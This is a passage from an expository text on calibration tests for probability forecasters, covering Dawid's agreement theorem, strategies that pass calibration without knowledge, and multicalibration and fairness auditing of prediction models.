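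Dawid found his own theorem disturbing. It applies to every coherent forecaster, meaning one whose probabilities obey the laws of probability and so never commit them to a set of bets that is certain to lose. Coherence is a weak requirement. Joseph Kadane, in a comment printed with the paper, pointed out that someone who is sure it will rain on every odd-numbered day and no other is coherent, and so must be certain of being calibrated too. A coherent forecaster also cannot use a bad record to correct a forecast. If it has rained on only 20% of the days forecast at 30%, the forecaster cannot lower the next 30% forecast to 20% for that reason, because the 30% already took the record into account and one event cannot have two probabilities on the same information. Kadane was less worried, because the certainty of being calibrated concerns only the infinitely distant future and no finite record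 contradicts it.

Dawid saw no dilemma for a constructed system, such as a diagnostic program tuned on past patients. Its users never thought it infallible, and they modify or discard it once its predictions clearly conflict with the outcomes. An auditor can apply the theorem to such a system. A model with the right probabilities will, in the long run, pass a calibration check on any permitted selection, so a clear failure on a rule chosen in advance counts against it.

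### Two forecasters who pass must agree

Dawid (1985), in *Calibration-Based Empirical Probability*, asked how far such tests can narrow down the forecasts. He allowed the computable selection rules, as Church had done for collectives. If two sequences of computable forecasts, pᵢ and qᵢ, both pass the test on every computable selection from the same sequence of outcomes, then pᵢ − qᵢ tends to zero.

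The core of the proof is to select the days on which they disagree. Suppose the first forecast is more than 10 points above the second on infinitely many days. A program can compute both forecasts the evening before, so "pick the days with pᵢ − qᵢ > 0.1" is a computable selection rule. On the days it picks, the average of the first forecasts is always at least 10 points above the average of the second. But both averages must approach the share of those days on which it rained, which is impossible. The same argument works with the forecasters swapped and for any other gap δ. So for every δ above zero, the two differ by more than δ on only finitely many days. (If the program can only approximate the forecasts, it can pick the days on which close approximations differ by more than δ/2.)

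With finite data, the argument still shows that at least one forecaster is wrong. If one forecaster says 70% and the other says 50% on the same 1,000 days, at least one of them must miss the observed frequency by 10 percentage points or more. Roth and colleagues later used such disagreements to reconcile two models on finite data.

The theorem needs no true probabilities, repeated trials or assumptions about the weather. In *On Individual Risk*, Dawid calls it remarkable that a condition on group frequencies should almost fix the individual values. But the theorem does not determine the forecast for any particular day, and two forecasters could disagree for the first million days. Dawid (2004), in *Probability, Causality and the Empirical World*, adds that no computable procedure can find the agreed values for every sequence, and that for some sequences there may be no forecasts that pass.

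### Probabilities relative to an information base

The agreed values also depend on what information the forecasters may use, which Dawid calls their information base. Suppose a barometer reads low on a random half of all days, and it rains on 80% of those days and 20% of the others. A forecaster without a barometer can only forecast 50% every day, and is calibrated on every selection of days that uses past rain alone. One with a barometer forecasts 80% when it reads low and 20% otherwise, and is also calibrated on selections that use the barometer. Their forecasts differ by 30 points every day. This does not contradict the theorem, because only someone with a barometer could select the days on which the second forecast is higher.

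An auditor who selects the low-barometer days will fail the first forecaster, who gives a 50% chance of rain on those days although it rains on 80% of them. Dawid would consider this unfair because he thinks the auditor should use all the information the forecaster had, but nothing else.

Dawid's simplest illustration is a score that sorts offenders into nine categories of risk. If the forecaster knows only the category, the forecasts pass exactly when everyone in a category gets the same probability and it matches the category's reoffending rate. With richer information the right probabilities would be different, and with enough of it they might all be 0 or 1. Dawid therefore sees no conflict between believing the world is deterministic and giving a 40% chance of rain. So one patient can have a 20% risk under a model that uses age and sex, and a 60% risk under a model that also uses blood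 tests, while each model passes every test that selects patients using only that model's inputs.

### Sequences that defeat a forecaster

In 1982 Dawid wondered whether a coherent forecaster could be calibrated on every possible sequence. He thought it doubtful but did not rule it out. A simple construction, which Vovk (2006), in *Defensive forecasting and competitive on-line prediction*, credits to Dawid's 1985 paper, defeats any forecaster whose method is deterministic:

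yₙ = 1 if pₙ < 1/2, and yₙ = 0 otherwise.

It rains on exactly the days when the forecast is below 50%. On both sets of days, the average forecast is off by at least 50 percentage points, so the expected calibration error is at least one half. If the forecaster is a computer program, a second program can run it and predict every day correctly, but a different sequence, built the same way, defeats the second program.

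Oakes, in *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist* (1985), settled Dawid's question with a random version. When the forecast is x, let it rain with probability f(x), where

f(x) = x + 1/2 for x ≤ 1/2, and f(x) = 1 − x for x > 1/2.

In the case behind Oakes's objection, it rains 80% of the time after a forecast of 30%, and 30% of the time after a forecast of 70%. Every other forecast that recurs indefinitely is also followed by rain at the wrong frequency. Oakes therefore objects that any coherent forecaster could be miscalibrated, even though Dawid's theorem implies that each one is certain of being calibrated.

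Both constructions assume that the weather responds to the forecast. Real weather does not, but a forecast of a bank run or a traffic jam can change what people do. The constructions also assume that a fixed method determines each forecast from the past, so an opponent can work it out before choosing the outcome.

### How to be calibrated without knowing anything

Some calibration tests are easy to pass without knowing the true probabilities. Vovk describes a forecaster who says 50% on the first day, and after that says 100% if it rained the day before and 0% if it did not. The errors yᵢ − pᵢ cancel from one day to the next, so their sum is always +1/2 or −1/2. If someone correctly gave 50% for each of 1,000 tosses of a fair coin, the sum of their errors would typically be about 16 away from zero. The ignorant forecaster therefore does better on overall calibration than one who knows the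 true probabilities. But an auditor who checks only the days with a forecast of 100% may find that it rained on only half of them.

Foster and Vohra (1998), in *Asymptotic Calibration*, showed that a forecaster can pass that check too, by randomising. They describe a game between the forecaster and an opponent called Nature, who chooses the weather. Nature may know the forecaster's method and all earlier forecasts, but has to fix each day's weather before the forecaster's random draw for that day. The forecaster wants a low calibration score,

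Σ over v of (nᵥ/t) · (rᵥ − v)²,

where nᵥ is the number of days out of t with forecast v and rᵥ is the share of those days on which it rained. This is the ECE with squared gaps.

Foster and Vohra (2011), in *Calibration*, give a short proof that such a forecaster exists:

1. Fix the number of days t, and let the forecaster use only the values 0, 1/k, 2/k, …, 1. Both players then have finitely many strategies, and the forecaster's loss is the calibration score.
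2. Suppose that Nature had to reveal its strategy first, including the odds with which it chooses among sequences. The forecaster could work out the probability of rain each day and round it to the nearest permitted value. On the days with forecast v, the probability of rain would be within 1/k of v, and over many days so would the frequency, apart from sampling noise. The expected score would be at most 1/k if t were large compared with k³.
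3. By von Neumann's minimax theorem, it makes no difference in such a game which player has to reveal a randomised strategy first. The forecaster therefore has one randomised strategy that keeps the expected score at or below 1/k on every sequence.

Only the second step uses Nature's strategy, and that step is hypothetical. The strategy in the third step requires no knowledge of the weather.

The minimax theorem does not give the strategy, but explicit recipes exist, and some are simple. Suppose the forecaster uses multiples of 10%. So far it has rained on 64% of the days forecast at 60% and on 62% of the days forecast at 70%, so the 60% forecasts have been 4 points too low and the 70% forecasts 8 points too high. The forecaster now says 60% with probability 2/3 and 70% with probability 1/3. Rain would make the record at 60% worse and the record at 70% better, and a dry day would do the reverse.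 With these odds the two effects cancel on average, except for a small remainder due to the 10-point spacing. If some value has a perfect record, the forecaster can just use it. Otherwise there is always a pair of neighbouring values like this, the lower one too low and the higher one too high, because 0% can never be too high and 100% can never be too low.

### Passing many selections at once

A stricter auditor also checks calibration on selected days. Foster and Vohra consider weather that repeats two dry days and two wet days, with a forecast of 50% every day. The forecaster passes on all days together, on odd days and on even days, but fails on the days that follow two dry ones, which are always wet. They ask how many such selections are enough to rule out ignorance.

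*Calibration with Many Checking Rules* (Sandroni, Smorodinsky and Vohra, 2003) showed that no countable number of checking rules is enough. Each rule selects days by looking at past outcomes. For any countable collection of these rules, and any division of the forecasts into countably many intervals, the paper constructs a forecasting scheme that works on every sequence of outcomes. In the long run, the scheme's average forecast matches the frequency of rain on each selection and within each interval. The collection may include every rule that a computer program can carry out.

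Dawid's agreement theorem may still help find the right forecasts, even though an ignorant forecaster can pass the same selections. The theorem applies only to forecasts that a program can compute, because otherwise no program could select the days of disagreement. Lehrer (2001), in *Any Inspection is Manipulable*, notes that the ignorant forecaster's scheme in his version of the result is not computable when the rules are all the computable ones. But any real auditor has only a finite list of computable rules, and for such a list an ordinary program can carry out such a scheme.

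Lehrer's scheme is deterministic. With two possible outcomes, the forecaster finds the rules that pick the next day each evening and looks up the average error on each rule's earlier picks. The forecaster then adds these errors together, giving less weight to rules that have already picked many days. If the total shows more rain than forecast, the forecaster says 100%, and if it shows less, 0%. The new error then cannot have the same sign as the total, so on balance it pushes the old errors back towards zero. Even if an auditor draws a rule at random from a known distribution, the forecaster will pass with probability one.

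This forecaster is wrong every day on Dawid's defeating sequence, yet passes every rule on the list because the errors of +1 and −1 cancel over the days each rule selects. An auditor who checked the days forecast at 100% would find no rain on any of them. That check uses the current forecast, whereas Lehrer's result covers rules that use only past outcomes and past forecasts. Sandroni and colleagues can include the current forecast only because they randomise. Because this forecaster is deterministic, "pick the days forecast at 100%" is also a rule about past outcomes, but it cannot be on the list the forecaster was built to pass. Wald's sequences had the same weakness, since each passed its own list and failed some further rule.

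Vovk, Takemura and Shafer (2005), in *Defensive Forecasting*, avoid randomising by restricting the auditor, an idea that Vovk dates to 2004. Their auditor is a gambler, as in Ville's theory. Each day the gambler states a stake S(p) for every forecast p that the forecaster might give, and then gains S(p)·(y − p). The restriction is that S must be continuous, so that a tiny change in the forecast cannot cause a jump in the stake. The forecaster can then respond as follows:

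- if S(p) = 0 for some p, give that forecast, so that the gambler gains nothing;
- if S is positive everywhere, say 100%, so that the gambler gains nothing if it rains and loses if it does not;
- if S is negative everywhere, say 0%, with the same result in reverse.

A continuous function that is never zero cannot change sign, so there are no other cases, and the gambler's money never grows. By mixing continuous bets, the gambler can test calibration at each forecast value and on groups defined by other information about the day. In *Four Facets of Forecast Felicity*, Derr and Williamson (2024) find that bets of this form, a stake times y − p, are the best a gambler can make against a probability forecast. They are also exactly the bets that test calibration.

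On Dawid's defeating sequence, defensive forecasts approach 50%. They are still miscalibrated on each side of 50%, but a gambler with continuous stakes cannot separate 49.99% from 50.01% sharply enough to profit. A practical auditor who rounds forecasts could not separate them reliably either. Vovk and colleagues also ran a simplified version on 1,000 random bits, followed by 1,000 zeros and then 1,000 ones. The forecasts stayed near 50% at first, fell fairly quickly once the zeros began, and rose again with the ones, lingering around 50% on the way. The program started with no information about the sequence and relied on each outcome to adjust its forecasts, as does every scheme in this family.

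### What a passed test is worth

Other tests share calibration's weakness. Foster and Vohra review a theorem, published by Alvaro Sandroni in 2003, about tests that give a verdict after a fixed number of days. If a forecaster who knows the true probabilities would pass such a test at least 95% of the time, whatever those probabilities are, then some randomised strategy also passes it at least 95% of the time on every sequence, without any knowledge of the process. Shmaya later extended the result to practically any test that uses only the forecasts actually made and the outcomes, even if the test never has to end.

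The proof again uses the minimax theorem. Nature gains nothing by randomising among probability distributions, because a mixture of distributions is itself a distribution. If the forecaster knew how Nature was randomising, they could forecast the resulting probabilities, and the test would have to pass those forecasts because they would be true. Keeping the test secret doesn't help if the forecaster knows which tests are possible and how likely each one is, since a random choice among good tests is also a good test.

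When forecasters know the test and learn each outcome before making the next forecast, a pass is not evidence of knowledge. If the test guarantees a true expert some probability of passing, a forecaster who knows nothing can use a strategy that passes with at least that probability. A failure is still evidence that the forecaster's probabilities were wrong. The psychologist Philip Tetlock found that pundits who predicted booms between 1985 and 2005 assigned a 65% probability to rosy scenarios that came true 15% of the time. Those who predicted doom assigned 70% to bleak scenarios that came true 12% of the time. Neither group had the right probabilities, and apparently neither was trying to game a calibration test.

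Calibrated forecasts can still be useful to the people who act on them, despite this result. *Proper Calibeating* (Foster and Hart, 2025) shows that when forecasts are calibrated, in the long run a user who always takes the best action for the stated probability could not have gained by switching to some other action on all the days with a given forecast. This holds for any bounded measure of gains and losses, even if the forecaster is ignorant. But the user may still gain less than they would have with a real expert's forecasts.

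Wojciech Olszewski and Sandroni devised a test that ignorant forecasters cannot pass. It examines the whole forecasting method, including what the forecaster would have said had the weather been different. The test can fail a forecaster in finite time, but Foster and Vohra warn that it may take extremely long to expose an ignorant one. It never declares a final pass, so it is of little use for certifying forecasters.

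### Scores, rivals and computing limits

*Calibeating* (Foster and Hart, 2022) recommends judging expertise by the Brier score, which is the mean squared error of the forecasts. It equals the calibration score plus a refinement score, which measures how mixed the outcomes are among days with the same forecast. On Dawid's alternating wet and dry days, a forecaster who says 75% before each wet day and 25% before each dry one has a calibration score of 0.0625. The refinement score is zero because each forecast is always followed by the same weather. A forecaster who always says 50% has a calibration score of zero and a refinement score of 0.25. The second forecaster therefore does better on a calibration test, although the first can tell wet days from dry ones and only needs to change 75% to 100% and 25% to 0%.

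The relabelling can also be done day by day. Foster and Hart replace each forecast with the share of rainy days among the earlier days with the same forecast. On any sequence, this lowers the Brier score in the long run by at least the original forecaster's calibration score. They call this calibeating. A randomised version is also calibrated, so a forecaster can gain calibration without losing expertise.

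The Brier score, however, has no natural pass mark. If each day is an independent toss of a fair coin, no forecaster can expect to score below 0.25, so a score of 0.25 could come from an ignorant forecaster or from the best one possible. How two forecasters compare can also depend on the scoring rule. In *Proper Calibeating*, Foster and Hart give an example of two perfectly calibrated forecasters in which the second matches the refinement of the first under squared error but not under another standard scoring rule.

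An auditor who compares forecasters with each other does not need a pass mark. Foster and Vohra describe a test by Yossi Feinberg and Colin Stewart that checks each forecaster's calibration on days selected by the other forecasters' predictions, much like the selection in Dawid's proof. A forecaster who does not know what the others will predict cannot prepare for this selection. Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein instead compare the probabilities each forecaster gave to the actual outcomes. If one forecaster says 70% and the other 50% on 100 days, and it rains on 70 of them, that record is about 3,700 times as likely under the first forecaster's probabilities as under the second's. If one of the two knows the truth, this kind of test can identify which within a fixed time. But Olszewski and Sandroni showed that if neither does, both can produce false forecasts that pass a comparative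 test, so a comparison certifies knowledge only if at least one forecaster has it.

In 2009, Lance Fortnow and Vohra limited the forecaster's computing power instead. Their test treats the outcomes as the binary digits of a large number followed by the digits of its factors. If the factors are correct, the test fails any forecaster who did not give them a high probability. Someone who knows how the sequence arises will know the factors and pass, but an ignorant forecaster has to factor the number, and nobody knows an efficient way to do that on an ordinary computer. Checking the factors takes only a multiplication, so a quick test can defeat any ignorant forecaster with realistic resources. The example is artificial and does not show that ordinary calibration tests are hard to game. Lehrer's method takes little computing when the list of selection rules is short. Foster and Vohra suggest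 that people should be suspicious when a vastly more complicated forecaster passes a simple test.

### A frozen model on fresh cases

Most audits of models differ from the weather forecaster's situation because the developer fixes the model beforehand, the auditor draws fresh cases independently from some population, and the model receives no outcomes during the audit.

In *On Individual Risk*, Dawid considers a second scenario, in which each person's information bears only on that person, and reaches essentially the same positive results. A model that gives the right probabilities for its inputs will pass a calibration check on any group selected using those inputs, apart from sampling error. Two models cannot both be calibrated on a sizeable group of cases if one always gives probabilities more than 10 percentage points higher than the other. The probabilities are still relative to an information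 base, which is now the model's set of inputs.

The defeating sequences don't carry over, because a population's outcomes don't usually depend on the model's predictions. A model that always gives the base rate is deterministic and calibrated. The exception is a model whose predictions change the outcomes, as when a hospital treats the patients that a risk score flags. Vovk gives an example in which correct predictions mislead. A decision-maker believes that the outcome will always be 0, and so chooses 0 and incurs a loss of 1 each round. The outcome copies the choice, so the belief is correct every time, and the decision-maker never finds out that choosing 1 would have brought no loss.

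The methods that let an ignorant forecaster pass also fail here, because they work by correcting past errors and a frozen model cannot react to any. The general minimax proof fails too, because a lottery over populations is not itself a population from which cases arrive independently. Suppose an auditor passes a model if its average prediction is within 5 points of the observed frequency on 1,000 fresh cases. A model with the right probabilities passes more than 99% of the time. Now suppose a coin toss decides whether the population's base rate is 30% or 70%. An ignorant developer must commit to an average prediction beforehand, and no single choice is near both rates, so the model will fail at least about half the time. By contrast, a forecaster who sees each outcome before making the next prediction could pass by repeating the previous outcome.

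A model with the wrong averages on the tested groups would probably fail on fresh cases, so a pass is evidence that those averages are right. It is not evidence that the model distinguishes between cases within those groups. To check that, an auditor still needs refinement scores or a comparison with a rival model, both of which work unchanged on frozen models. The factoring test has no purpose here, because an ignorant forecaster has no feedback to exploit.

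Developers update many deployed models from time to time. If a hospital model's forecasts are 5 points too low in one quarter, its developer can make them 5 points too high in the next, and an auditor who pools the two quarters may find no error. The auditor should test each version separately, on cases whose outcomes the developer could not have seen when finalizing that version.

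## 2017–2018: subgroups defined by what a computation can identify

A model that passes a calibration audit may still be miscalibrated for groups the auditor did not check. Before 2017, researchers on algorithmic fairness usually checked only a few groups, perhaps each race and each sex. Two teams then independently argued that this missed too much. They could not check every group either, so both chose groups that some limited kind of computation can identify.

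### Lists that are too short or too long

Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2018) imagine a population in which race (black or white) and sex are independent and evenly split. A classifier, which is a model that answers yes or no instead of giving a probability, accepts black men and white women and rejects everyone else. It accepts half of each sex and half of each race, but no black women. *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* calls this fairness gerrymandering, and it can happen by accident or by design. In the example of the 4,000 questions, the errors cancel in the same way within each language and each subject.

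Hébert-Johnson and colleagues worried that a learning algorithm could neglect a disadvantaged community. Suppose that few of the community's members repay their loans. A bank's algorithm may concentrate on telling good borrowers from bad ones elsewhere, where the bank can make more money, and give everyone in the community the same low probability of repayment. If that probability equals the community's average repayment rate, the model is perfectly calibrated on the community, but creditworthy members still can't get a loan.

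Checking every subset is no solution, since only perfect predictions would pass, and nobody can learn those from a small sample.

### An experiment on crime data

Kearns and colleagues tried a middle course on Communities and Crime, a public data set of 1,994 American communities with 122 features taken from census, police and crime statistics of the 1990s. The task was to predict whether a community was among the 30% with the most violent crime. They treated 18 features as protected, most of them about race, such as the racial make-up of the residents and of the police force. Each group was defined by a linear threshold rule and contained the communities for which a weighted sum of the 18 features was above some cut-off. There are far too many of these rules to check one by one.

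The team measured false positives, which here are lower-crime communities that the classifier labels as high-crime. It weighted each group's gap by the group's size:

unfairness = (share of all communities that are lower-crime members of the group) × (gap between the group's false positive rate and the overall rate).

An unfairness of 0.025 therefore allows a gap of 25 percentage points on a group that contains about 200 lower-crime communities, a tenth of the data.

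Two programs trained the classifier by playing a game. One searched for an accurate classifier. The other searched for the group with the greatest unfairness, and if that unfairness was above a set limit, the first program was penalized for that group from then on. Most runs settled after 6,000 to 8,000 rounds. Depending on the limit, the results ranged from an error of about 12% with an unfairness of 0.025 to an error of about 21% with no unfairness. Even the strictest classifier was more accurate than labelling every community as lower-crime, which gives an error of about 30%.

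All these figures come from the same 1,994 communities that the programs trained on, so they do not show how the classifiers would perform elsewhere. "No unfairness" means that the second program, which searched by linear regression, found none.

### Groups that a limited computation can recognise

Hébert-Johnson and colleagues put a group in C if it makes up at least a share γ of the population and some computation of limited size can identify its members from the data on each case. Their examples of such computations are conjunctions of four attributes (for instance "female, over 60, self-employed and renting"), small decision trees, and circuits of a given size. A circuit is a network of and-, or- and not-gates, and its size is the number of gates. The groups may overlap and need not involve race or sex.

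Church had allowed every selection rule that a program of any length can carry out. A limit on size leaves only finitely many rules. An auditor can raise the limit, which can only strengthen the guarantee, because a predictor that is multicalibrated on a class is also multicalibrated on every smaller class inside it. For cases described by 20 yes-or-no attributes, conjunctions give the following numbers of groups. The shares are calculated assuming that the attributes are independent and evenly split.

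| Attributes in each conjunction | Number of groups | Share of the population in each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 1/2 |
| 2 | 760 | 1/4 |
| 4 | 77,520 | 1/16 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | about one in a million |

Calibration on every group in the last row would require knowing the right average for each possible profile, which would take many millions of labelled cases. The minimum share γ removes this requirement by excluding small groups. With γ = 5%, conjunctions of four attributes are large enough to include, but conjunctions of five are not.

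At its broadest, C could contain every sufficiently large group that a polynomial-size circuit can recognise, roughly those that a practical algorithm could pick out. It would still exclude nearly all subsets. A random set of people has no description much shorter than a list of its members, and Hébert-Johnson and colleagues think it unreasonable to demand calibration on such a set.

A rich class of subgroups cannot make up for poor data. If the bank's records show only whether an applicant belongs to the disadvantaged community, no computation on them can pick out the community's creditworthy members. The guarantee is also defined relative to the outcomes in the data, so it does not correct for discrimination that has already shaped them.

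### Find a violation, correct it, repeat

The definition would be of little use if no predictor could meet it. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues show that one always exists by giving an algorithm that finds it:

1. Give every case the probability 1/2. Divide the range from 0 to 1 into intervals of width λ, so that nearly equal predictions count as equal.
2. Take a group in C and an interval, and collect the group's cases whose predictions lie in that interval. Skip this slice if it holds less than a share αλ of the group.
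3. Compare the slice's average prediction with the share of its cases that have outcome 1. If the gap is larger than α, add it to every prediction in the slice, cutting off at 0 and 1.
4. Continue until no slice of any group needs correcting. Then replace the predictions in each interval by their average.

Each subgroup has at most 1/λ slices, so the skipped slices together hold at most a share α of the subgroup. This is why a small fraction of each subgroup is exempt.

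A correction can miscalibrate a group that was calibrated before, because it moves cases from one interval to another. The algorithm therefore has to recheck groups, and it isn't obvious that it will ever finish. The proof that it does uses the squared error.

Suppose a slice makes up a share μ of the population, and the average of y − p(x) on the slice is g, where g is at least α in size. Adding g to every prediction in the slice lowers the average squared error there by

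E( (y − p(x))² ) − E( (y − p(x) − g)² ) = 2g · E( y − p(x) ) − g² = 2g² − g² = g².

Each correction lowers the average squared error over the whole population by μg², which is at least μα². Clipping the predictions to the range from 0 to 1 never raises it, since y is always 0 or 1. The average squared error starts at no more than 1 and can't fall below 0, so there can be at most 1/(μα²) corrections. If every prediction starts at 1/2, the error starts at 1/4 and the limit is 1/(4μα²).

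The smallest slice that the algorithm corrects has μ = αλγ. With λ = α, the limit on the number of corrections is of the order of 1/(α⁴γ), which comes to 50,000 for a tolerance of 10 points and groups of at least 5%. For multiaccuracy the limit is 500, because the algorithm corrects whole groups and μ is therefore at least γ.

These limits are the same whether C contains 760 groups or several billion, because every correction reduces the same squared error.

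With real data, the algorithm has to estimate each gap from a sample. If it keeps reusing the same sample, what it found earlier affects which slices it checks next, so after many corrections it may be fitting noise. Drawing fresh cases for every correction would solve this but waste labels. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues instead have the algorithm submit its current average for a slice and receive either confirmation that the average is close enough or a slightly noisy version of the correct one. The noise comes from differential privacy, a set of techniques that limit any single record's influence on an answer. The number of labelled cases needed then grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups. Going from the 760 pairs to the 77,520 conjunctions of four multiplies that logarithm by 1.7.

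### The 4,000 questions again

In the example, the model answers 90% of questions correctly in English law and in other-language medicine, and 50% in the other two cells. Let C contain the whole set, the four single-attribute groups and the four pairs, with a tolerance of 5 points, and treat the observed frequencies as exact. The algorithm goes through the groups in that order:

| Correction | Slice | Old prediction | Share right | New prediction | Squared error afterwards |
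|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | all questions | 50% | 70% | 70% | 0.21 |
| 2 | English law | 70% | 90% | 90% | 0.20 |
| 3 | English medicine | 70% | 50% | 50% | 0.19 |
| 4 | other-language law | 70% | 50% | 50% | 0.18 |
| 5 | other-language medicine | 70% | 90% | 90% | 0.17 |

After the first correction, the prediction for every question is 70%, and all four single-attribute groups pass. If the class contained only those groups, the algorithm would stop and return the constant 70%. Because the class also contains the pairs, the algorithm continues and finds the far more useful predictor that assigns each cell its own accuracy.

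The order of the checks affects which corrections the algorithm makes. Suppose it returns to the top of its list after each correction. Once the algorithm has changed its English law predictions to 90%, the other 3,000 questions still have a prediction of 70%, but only 1,900 of the answers are right, or 63.3%. The whole set now fails at 70%, although it passed earlier, and the algorithm lowers all 3,000 predictions to 63.3%. It makes seven corrections instead of five and ends with the same predictor.

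Both routes take far fewer corrections than the upper bound from the general argument. That bound is 400 at this tolerance, because every slice in this example holds at least a quarter of the questions.

### How large the predictor becomes

The list of corrections is the predictor. For a new case, p(x) starts at 1/2. Each correction, applied in order, adds its gap to p(x) if the case belongs to the correction's group and the current value of p(x) lies in the correction's interval. For the 4,000 questions, the list has five lines.

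This gives a theorem about size. If a circuit of size s can recognise each group in C, and each group makes up at least a share γ of the population, then some α-multicalibrated predictor has a circuit of size

O( s / (α⁴γ) ),

where O(…) means "up to a constant factor". The predictor contains one copy of a group's circuit, plus a little arithmetic, for each correction. The result holds however complicated the true probabilities are. A predictor can therefore pass on all the groups in C and still be hopelessly wrong about individuals, because it only needs to be about as complicated as the tests it faces.

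Hébert-Johnson and colleagues describe this predictor as only slightly larger than the circuits for the groups. That description is generous, because the factor 1/(α⁴γ) is 200,000 at a tolerance of 10 points and a minimum share of 5%. But this factor is a worst case, and the example suggests that real predictors may be much smaller.

*From Pseudorandomness to Multi-Group Fairness and Back* (Dwork, Lin and colleagues, 2023) treats each function in C as a distinguisher, a test for telling real outcomes from outcomes simulated with the predictor's probabilities. Dwork and colleagues prove that a small predictor cannot, in general, pass a class of much more complicated tests, even for multiaccuracy. This differs from cryptography, where researchers know of small generators whose output looks random to much larger tests. A developer who wants to satisfy auditors with richer classes must therefore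 expect to need larger models.

### The effect on accuracy

In the crime experiment, removing all the unfairness that the search could find raised the error from about 12% to about 21%. Multicalibration does not require a comparable loss of accuracy. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove that, for any collection of predictors, some α-multicalibrated predictor has a mean squared distance from the true probabilities at most 6α greater than that of the best predictor in the collection. To construct this predictor, they add groups to C, each made up of the cases to which one predictor in the collection gives roughly the same value. If calibrating on these groups changes a predictor's values a lot, the change must be an improvement, apart from a small error term.

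The two results differ because the true probabilities are calibrated on every group but need not have equal false positive rates. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues illustrate this with rain forecasts for ten winter days in two cities. The forecast is an 80% chance of rain every day in city A, where it rains on eight days, and a 20% chance every day in city B, where it rains on two. Both forecasts are calibrated, but the mayor of A may complain that her city's sunny days were given a much higher chance of rain than B's. Nobody could have told the sunny days from the rainy ones beforehand, so the forecaster could satisfy her only by making the forecasts worse.

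Some people would accept worse predictions to equalize error rates, and Hébert-Johnson and colleagues agree that this can be right. For example, a group's salaries may be low because of past discrimination, and a lender may want to correct for that. Calibration would hinder this correction because it ties the predictions to the outcomes as they are.

### Auditing as a learning problem

The slowest step in the algorithm is the search for a violated group. With 100 yes-or-no attributes, a computer can check all of the about 63 million conjunctions of four attributes one at a time, but there are about 5 × 10⁴⁷ conjunctions of any length, too many for any computer to list.

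Both teams linked this search to weak agnostic learning, a well-known problem in learning theory. A learner receives labeled cases. If some member of C predicts the labels clearly better than a coin toss, the learner must return a rule that also beats a coin toss, though possibly by less. The learning is "agnostic" because it does not assume that any member of C fits the labels well.

The link is easiest to see for acceptance rates. Suppose a classifier accepts half the population, and a group with share a of the population has an acceptance rate of 1/2 + b. Someone who knows only who is in the group tries to guess the classifier's decisions, and guesses "accept" for members and "reject" for everyone else. The guess is right for

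- a · (1/2 + b) of the population, the members whom the classifier accepts;
- (1 − a)/2 + ab of the population, the non-members whom it rejects.

The second figure follows because the overall rate is 1/2, so the extra ab acceptances inside the group must be offset by ab fewer outside it. The two figures add up to 1/2 + 2ab. Kearns and colleagues use the product ab, size times gap, to measure unfairness in acceptance rates. By this measure, a group is treated unfairly exactly to the extent that knowing who belongs to it helps someone guess the decisions. (If b is negative, the opposite guess works.) In the race-and-sex example, black men have a = 1/4 and b = 1/2, so guessing that the classifier accepts only black men is right three quarters of the time, while a guess based on sex alone is right half the time.

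Kearns and colleagues prove the equivalence by a reduction in each direction. An auditor who has a learner can give it people's protected attributes as inputs and the classifier's decisions as labels. If C contains an unfair group, the learner returns a rule that beats a coin toss, and either the people for whom the rule predicts "accept" or the remaining people form an unfair group. In the other direction, someone with an auditing method can take any data with equal numbers of each label and treat the labels as a classifier's decisions. If the method finds an unfair group, membership in it predicts the labels. For false positive rates, the same arguments apply to the cases whose true outcome is 0.

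Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove a parallel result for learning a multicalibrated predictor. To use a learner, take the cases with prediction v and label each with its error, y − v. All other cases get the label 0. If a group in C is miscalibrated at v, membership in it is correlated with these labels, and the learner returns some function h, with values between −1 and 1, that is also correlated with them. The function need not belong to C. If the average of h(x) · (y − v), counting 0 for all other cases, is at least τ, then adding τ · h(x) to the predictions at v lowers the squared error by at least

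2τ² − τ² = τ².

By the same reasoning, the algorithm makes at most 1/(4τ²) corrections when it starts at 1/2, even though it may never identify which group in C was miscalibrated. It no longer has to list the groups, so its running time depends only on how long the learner takes.

In the reverse direction, an algorithm that quickly learns a multicalibrated predictor for every set of true probabilities would give a quick weak agnostic learner for C. When the data have about as many 1s as 0s, the learner can fit a predictor p that is multicalibrated on C and on the whole population, then guess 1 wherever p(x) is above one half. If 1s are much more common than 0s in some large group in C, p must give high values to much of that group, because it is calibrated there. Since p is also calibrated on the whole population, most cases with high values have label 1, so the guesses beat a coin toss.

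Checking a trained model for calibration on subgroups can be as hard as training one. Suppose a model predicts 50% for every case, and half the outcomes are 1. If the model is miscalibrated on a group, membership in that group helps predict the outcome, so finding such a group requires learning to predict outcomes.

### Hard in the worst case, often workable in practice

Theorists believe that agnostic learning is hard even for simple classes, and if it is, so is auditing. Kearns and colleagues show that, under standard assumptions about computing, no polynomial-time method can audit all conjunctions of yes-or-no attributes, or all linear threshold groups, for some populations. Checking whether a classifier is fair can therefore be hard, as earlier researchers had shown for training a fair one. For multicalibration, Hébert-Johnson and colleagues show under cryptographic assumptions that the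 learning time must in the worst case grow at least as fast as some fixed power of the number of groups in C. A good algorithm may thus be faster than searching the whole list of groups, but it cannot always avoid a running time that grows very rapidly with the number of attributes.

Computing time is a bigger obstacle than data. Kearns and colleagues showed that, with d yes-or-no attributes, about d/ε² cases are enough to estimate the rates of 2ᵈ groups to within ε, though later work found that calibration can require considerably more.

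The equivalence is also useful in practice, because it holds separately for each data set. People routinely train logistic regressions, boosted trees and neural networks on problems that are hard in the worst case. If one of these methods can predict a classifier's decisions from protected attributes, or a model's errors from any attributes, its predictions identify a group that the auditor should examine. The auditor does not have to trust the method, because anyone can confirm the finding by counting the group's outcomes on fresh cases.

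A search that finds nothing is much weaker evidence, because the method may have missed a violated group in C. The race-and-sex example shows how easily that can happen. "Black men" is a linear threshold group, since it contains everyone who scores above 1.5 when being black and being male each count for one point. But a linear regression of the classifier's decisions on race and sex gives both attributes a weight of zero, since neither predicts the decisions by itself. The method that Kearns and colleagues used on the crime data would therefore miss the violation in their own opening example, although the group belongs to the class they were searching. An auditor who checks all pairs of attributes would find it, as would a regression that includes the product of race and sex. A certificate based on such a search should either name the method or cover only the groups that the auditor checked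 individually.

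## 2020–2025: what the auditor may see of the model

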